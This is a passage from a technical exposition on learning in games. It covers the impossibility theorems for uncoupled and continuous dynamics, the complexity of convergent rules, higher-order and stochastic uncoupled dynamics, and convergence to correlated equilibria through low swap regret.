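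If players add up their gradient steps, project only the total onto the policy space, and converge to a strict equilibrium, they reach it exactly after finitely many episodes, even with noisy rewards. The total eventually lies so far beyond a corner of the policy space that later noise cannot move its projection away from that corner. For Reinforce with projection after every step and step sizes that shrink as 1/n, Giannou and colleagues obtained a mean squared distance from the equilibrium of order 1/√n, provided the players stay near the equilibrium and the initial step is large enough. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.001 after a million episodes.

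In the market game with γ = 0.9, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both strict equilibria, so each attracts players who start near it. Which one they reach depends on where they start and on luck in the early episodes. Giannou and colleagues note that, as in games without states, multiple attractors and unlucky noise rule out a global guarantee unless the game has more structure. Some stochastic games have no strict equilibrium, and for those the theorem gives no guarantee from any starting point.

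## What no learning rule can guarantee in every game

Every sound convergence guarantee so far has required a special class of games or a start close to an equilibrium. Several impossibility theorems limit what a better rule could achieve. Each theorem makes assumptions about what the players know, what they remember and what counts as convergence, so a rule that breaks one of these assumptions may still succeed.

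### Players who know only their own payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoffs. The updates may depend on the player's own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies. So if a player has the same payoffs in two games, an uncoupled rule updates that player's strategy in the same way in both whenever everyone's current strategies are the same. Fictitious play, the replicator equation and gradient play are uncoupled, but ON-SGSP is not, because its players use one another's rewards.

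Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, considered families of games in which every game has exactly one equilibrium. They looked for a differential equation with these properties in every game of the family:

- The velocity is a smooth function of the players' current strategies, with no other variables.
- The equilibrium is a rest point.
- All eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the equilibrium have negative real parts.

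Without uncoupledness this is easy, because players who know everyone's payoffs can work out where the equilibrium is and move straight toward it. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule has all three properties if the family contains every game close to a certain one, however narrowly we define "close".

The proof for finite games uses a version of Jordan's game in which each of the three players wants to mismatch the next. Player i earns aᵢ for playing the first action when the next player plays the second, 1 for playing the second when the next player plays the first, and nothing otherwise. Player i is indifferent when the next player uses the first action with probability aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ), so each player's equilibrium strategy depends only on the previous player's payoffs. If every aᵢ is 1, each player chooses each action with probability 1/2 in equilibrium.

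Raising a₃ from 1 to 51/49 moves the equilibrium to (0.51, 0.5, 0.5), where player 1 uses the first action with probability 0.51 and the others still use each action with probability 0.5. A rule that works in the new game must keep player 1's strategy fixed at this point. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also keep player 1's strategy fixed there in the original game.

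The same holds for every probability near 0.5. Player 1's velocity therefore does not depend on player 1's own strategy, so the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. The other two diagonal entries are zero by the same argument. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

The proof doesn't assume that players try to raise their payoffs. Earlier negative results, starting with Shapley's, covered rules under which players do so in some way. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that convergence can't be guaranteed in every game because players lack information about one another.

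Convergence can also fail without mixed strategies. In their second example, two players each choose a point in a disk, and each wants to match a function of the other's choice. Near the center, this function doubles a point's distance from the center. The only equilibrium is strict and has both players at the center. If each player moves straight toward the best reply, then near the center dx/dt = 2y − x and dy/dt = 2x − y. The eigenvalues are 1 and −3, so the equilibrium is unstable. The theorem implies that every other uncoupled rule also fails in some game in the family.

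One way around the theorem is to give up exact equilibrium. Smooth best response dynamics are uncoupled, yet above temperature 1/4 they attract nearby play to the equilibrium of Jordan's game, where every player mixes 50-50. The theorem does not cover them because their rest points are Nash distributions, which need not be exact equilibria. For example, with a₃ = 51/49 and a temperature of 0.5, player 1 settles at a probability of about 0.505, while the equilibrium probability is 0.51.

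### Does the theorem cover players with different speeds?

If each player learns at a fixed speed, the rule is still uncoupled. The speeds multiply the rows of the Jacobian by positive numbers, which leaves the zeros on the diagonal unchanged. The theorem therefore applies at every fixed speed ratio.

The impossibility result does not apply to the reduced equation for truly separate timescales. With two players, that equation contains β₂(π₁), the fast player 2's reply to π₁, which depends on player 2's payoffs. Each player still learns only from their own rewards, but player 2's behavior gives player 1 indirect information about player 2's payoffs.

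However, separating the timescales does not guarantee convergence for a rule whose rest points are exact equilibria. By the argument above, if players 1 and 2 each play their two actions with equal probability in Jordan's game, such a rule must leave player 3's strategy unchanged wherever it is near one half. If player 3 is the fastest, its equation therefore has a continuum of rest points, whereas Borkar's theorem requires exactly one. Leslie and Collins's players can use separate timescales in this game because smoothing gives each of them a single best response. Even with smoothing, the slow player in the five-action game never settles at low temperatures.

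### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped uncoupledness altogether. Their rules may use everyone's payoffs, but each must be deterministic and continuous, and the next position must depend only on the current strategies. Every Nash equilibrium must be a rest point. They also require a continuous function V that falls along every path outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set. They proved that no rule meets these conditions in this game, which Kohlberg and Mertens had studied in 1986:

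| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria of this game form a closed loop with six sides:

(1, 1) → (1, 3) → (2, 3) → (2, 2) → (3, 2) → (3, 1) → (1, 1)

Along each side, one player mixes two actions with equal payoffs, and the other player has no better reply. For example, Column earns 1 from both actions on the side from (1, 1) to (1, 3).

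The obstacle is topological. If such a V existed, the rule would eventually carry all strategies into a thin tube around the loop, while the equilibria on the loop stayed fixed. The full strategy space has no holes, so it contains a disk whose edge is the loop. The rule would move this disk continuously into the tube without moving its edge. But the tube has a hole through the middle, so no disk inside it can have the loop as its edge. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, which describes the holes in the region around an attractor.

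The players can still reach an equilibrium in this game. Milionis and colleagues discuss a similar case on a round disk, where every point moves straight up with speed 1 − x² − y². The speed is zero only on the edge, so the rest points are exactly the points on the edge, and every path converges to one of them. But a path that starts just above the bottom of the disk crosses to the top, and V would have to fall along this path even though it has the same value at both ends. The theorem therefore rules out making the whole set of equilibria stable, but it does not rule out convergence to an equilibrium from every start.

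The game is also exceptional because it is degenerate, meaning that some mixed strategy that uses k actions has more than k best replies among the opponent's actions. Almost all games are non-degenerate and have a finite, odd number of equilibria. For these games, Milionis and colleagues gave a rule that meets all their conditions. Under this rule, the players' strategies move straight toward one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best reply. This speed is zero at every equilibrium, so the other equilibria are rest points too.

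A second theorem in the paper covers a set of games with positive volume. An ε-equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. In these games, no learning rule can keep every ε-equilibrium fixed and also converge, in the paper's sense, to the set of all of them. Numerical results in its preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, put ε as high as about 0.09 for payoffs between 0 and 1. Few learning rules stop at every approximate equilibrium, so the theorem probably excludes fewer rules than its wide range of games suggests.

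### Convergent rules that are too hard to compute

The drawback of the rule that heads straight for an equilibrium is that the players must find the equilibrium before they start. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) asked whether every convergent rule has a similar problem. They call a rule locally tractable if each step can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game, though the number of steps may still be exponential.

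Their results use the complexity class PPAD, which contains the search problems that a computer can efficiently translate into finding a Nash equilibrium. Each of these problems therefore has a solution, but it may be hard to find. If P = PPAD, a computer could find an equilibrium of any two-player game in polynomial time, but most researchers think P = PPAD is unlikely.

Computing the direct rule is as hard as finding an equilibrium. From any point, the rule's direction defines a line that contains an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues showed that a computer can find all the equilibria on a given line in polynomial time. If the direct rule were locally tractable in every game, P would therefore equal PPAD.

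They also constructed a second rule for non-degenerate games, which divides the strategy space into slices and uses different equilibria as targets in different slices. If the game has only one equilibrium, the rule points directly at it from every point. If there are several, the rule blends the directions of neighboring slices to remain continuous, so from almost every point it doesn't point exactly at any of them. Checking the direction at a single random point would therefore almost certainly show whether the equilibrium is unique. Deciding uniqueness is NP-hard, so a locally tractable version of this rule would imply that randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently.

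Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if every game has a locally tractable rule that converges to an equilibrium from every starting point, then P = PPAD. The known hardness of finding equilibria does not prove the conjecture, because such a rule could take exponentially many steps even though each is easy to compute.

They did prove a related result for rules whose Lyapunov function is also easy to compute. With such a rule, finding an equilibrium would reduce to making improvements until none remain, and all of PPAD would belong to the class of problems that such local search can solve. Researchers generally doubt this as well.

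A proof of the full conjecture may need new methods. The usual approach would treat the convergent rule as a black box, evaluate it at a polynomial number of points, and compute an equilibrium from the resulting steps. Biggar and colleagues showed that this approach fails unless P = PPAD, because a rule can converge even if its steps at those points contain no new information. At the chosen points, the rule can take tiny steps in a direction that is easy to compute without the rule, and outside small balls around those points it can jump straight to an equilibrium.

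The conjecture was open when they published it in February 2026. A paper by Soleymani and colleagues from later that year discusses the work but mentions no proof or refutation.

### First-order equilibria in continuous games

Soleymani and colleagues extended the topological argument to games in which players choose numbers from bounded ranges. At a first-order equilibrium, the slope of each player's payoff is zero or negative in every direction that player can move. If the set of first-order equilibria contains a loop or a higher-dimensional hole, no continuous, deterministic rule can both keep every point of the set fixed and bring all starting points uniformly close to it.

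The theorem allows step sizes to change over time, and under mild conditions it covers extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods. It does not cover rules that are random or discontinuous, converge to one selected equilibrium, or keep moving along the set of equilibria.

Their main example is a zero-sum game in which each player chooses a point in a cube with sides from 0 to 1. Player 1 chooses x and earns

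φ(x) + |x − y|²/2, where φ(x) = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₂

Player 2 loses this amount, so it wants to choose y = x. Player 1's slope is then the slope of φ. At the first-order equilibria, both players choose the same point, which can be any point on a loop of six of the cube's edges or the cube's center.

This example is weaker evidence against learning than it may seem, because the isolated center point alone rules out uniform attraction. A continuous rule maps the connected strategy space to a connected set, which cannot lie within the union of two separate neighborhoods and contain a fixed point in each. The same argument rules out uniform attraction in the battle of the sexes and any other game with several isolated equilibria. Milionis and colleagues avoid this problem by letting V take different values on different pieces of the equilibrium set.

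No point on the loop is even a local Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gains from distance, and φ does not change along the six edges, so if player 1 alone moves a distance δ along an edge, the gain is δ²/2. The center is not a local Nash equilibrium either.

Learning at separate speeds does reach this set. If player 2 learns much faster than player 1, y stays close to x, and φ increases along solutions of player 1's limit equation until they reach a first-order equilibrium.

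### Learning rules with extra memory

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem assumes that the players' current strategies are the only variables. A higher-order rule adds others, such as a running average of past payoffs. For example, a player can compare current payoffs with this average to estimate how fast payoffs are changing, and respond to a forecast of payoffs. The rule is still uncoupled. At rest the forecast equals the current payoff, so the equilibria remain rest points.

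In Jordan's game, this is enough to make the fair-coin equilibrium locally stable. Under the replicator equation, the eigenvalues there are −0.5 and about 0.25 ± 0.43i, so play spirals away. If each player instead responds to the current payoff plus γ times its rate of change, and the running average covers a short enough period, nearby play converges to the equilibrium for γ between 1 and 4. At γ = 2, the three eigenvalues that remain after the averages have adjusted all have real part −0.25.

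In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) consider any finite game with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability and satisfies a regularity condition that almost all games meet. They prove that some higher-order replicator rule makes this equilibrium attract nearby play, and that the same rule works in all sufficiently similar games. Their proof treats learning as a control problem in which each player stabilizes the system using only their own payoffs. They also extend the result to players who see only the rewards they receive.

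The theorem is local, and it allows a different rule for each game. Toonsi and Shamma showed that no single higher-order rule works in every game. They constructed two four-player games from the same payoff matrices. In one, each player's payoff depends on the next player around a ring. In the other, the players form two separate pairs. No rule in a broad class makes nearby play converge exponentially fast to the mixed equilibrium in both games.

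Both Jacobians contain the same blocks, but an odd number of column swaps turns one into the other, so their determinants have opposite signs. If all eigenvalues of a matrix have negative real parts, its determinant is positive when the dimension is even and negative when it is odd. The two Jacobians have the same dimension, so at most one can be stable. Players who don't know which of the two games they are in therefore cannot choose a rule that is stable in both.

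Extra memory can also make a rule behave unreasonably outside the game it was designed for. A reasonable player should eventually choose the best action if payoffs stop changing. Toonsi and Shamma found that some mixed equilibria can attract play only if the variables that store the extra memory are themselves unstable, and a player using such a rule may fail to settle on the best action even when payoffs are constant.

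### Random search

The topological theorems do not apply to rules that involve chance. Milionis and colleagues point out that players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually come close to an equilibrium, although this may take exponential time. The players also need a way to recognize an equilibrium and stay there.

*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) showed that uncoupled rules can reach a Nash equilibrium if they combine random experiments with memory. If a game has an equilibrium in which each player uses a single action, players need to remember only the last two rounds. Under one simple rule, a player repeats their action if everyone repeated their actions in the last two rounds and the player's own action was a best reply. Otherwise, the player chooses an action at random. Once the players play an equilibrium twice in a row,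 nobody changes again, and they have a positive probability of reaching this point from any other situation.

The rule searches at random, so it becomes very slow in large games. With ten players, two actions each and a single equilibrium, players choosing at random play the equilibrium with probability 1/1,024 in each round. They must do so twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average.

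Mixed equilibria are harder to recognize because players must judge a strategy from random outcomes. Hart and Mas-Colell cite a rule by Foster and Young under which play stays close to equilibrium most of the time but leaves every neighborhood of the equilibria infinitely often. This is weaker than convergence but may be enough for players who can tolerate occasional departures from equilibrium.

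### Correlated equilibrium as a weaker target

Players can also aim for a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying alone, whatever action the mediator recommends. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' recommendations are independent.

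In Shapley's game, the mediator could pick one of the six cells in which someone scores, each with probability 1/6. If the mediator tells Row to play 1, Column is equally likely to play 2 or 3. Row then expects 1/2 from playing 1, 1/2 from 2 and nothing from 3, so Row has no reason to disobey. The same holds for Row's other recommendations and for Column's, so this distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Players who discount old play at a constant rate and follow Shapley's cycle also spend a sixth of their time in each of these cells, so over many laps the frequencies of their joint play approach this equilibrium without a mediator.

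The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities assigned to the cells of the payoff table, so linear programming can find one efficiently from the table. This avoids the PPAD-hardness of computing a Nash equilibrium.

Uncoupled rules can reach the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously suggest a law of conservation of coordination, which requires some coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule. A correlated equilibrium allows the players' actions to depend on one another, and the shared history of play can create this dependence.

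The learning rules that achieve this keep swap regret low. Swap regret is the most a player could have gained in hindsight by replacing every use of an action with another, where each action can have its own replacement. If everyone's swap regret after T rounds is at most R, then no player could gain more than R/T per round by disobeying a mediator who recommends actions drawn at random from the record of joint play.

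Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*, gave a rule whose swap regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T, even if the players do not know the size of the payoffs in advance. The players need to see the expected payoff of each action in every round. The possible gain per round from swapping actions is of order n^1.5 · m^2.5 · log T/T for n players with m actions each. For two players with three actions each and payoffs of at most 1, this is about 0.0006 after a million rounds, up to a constant.

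Unlike the coarse correlated equilibria that ordinary no-regret learners reach, a correlated equilibrium never uses a strictly dominated action, because a player told to play one would gain by switching to the action that dominates it. But low swap regret constrains only the overall record of play, and the players' strategies may keep changing forever.
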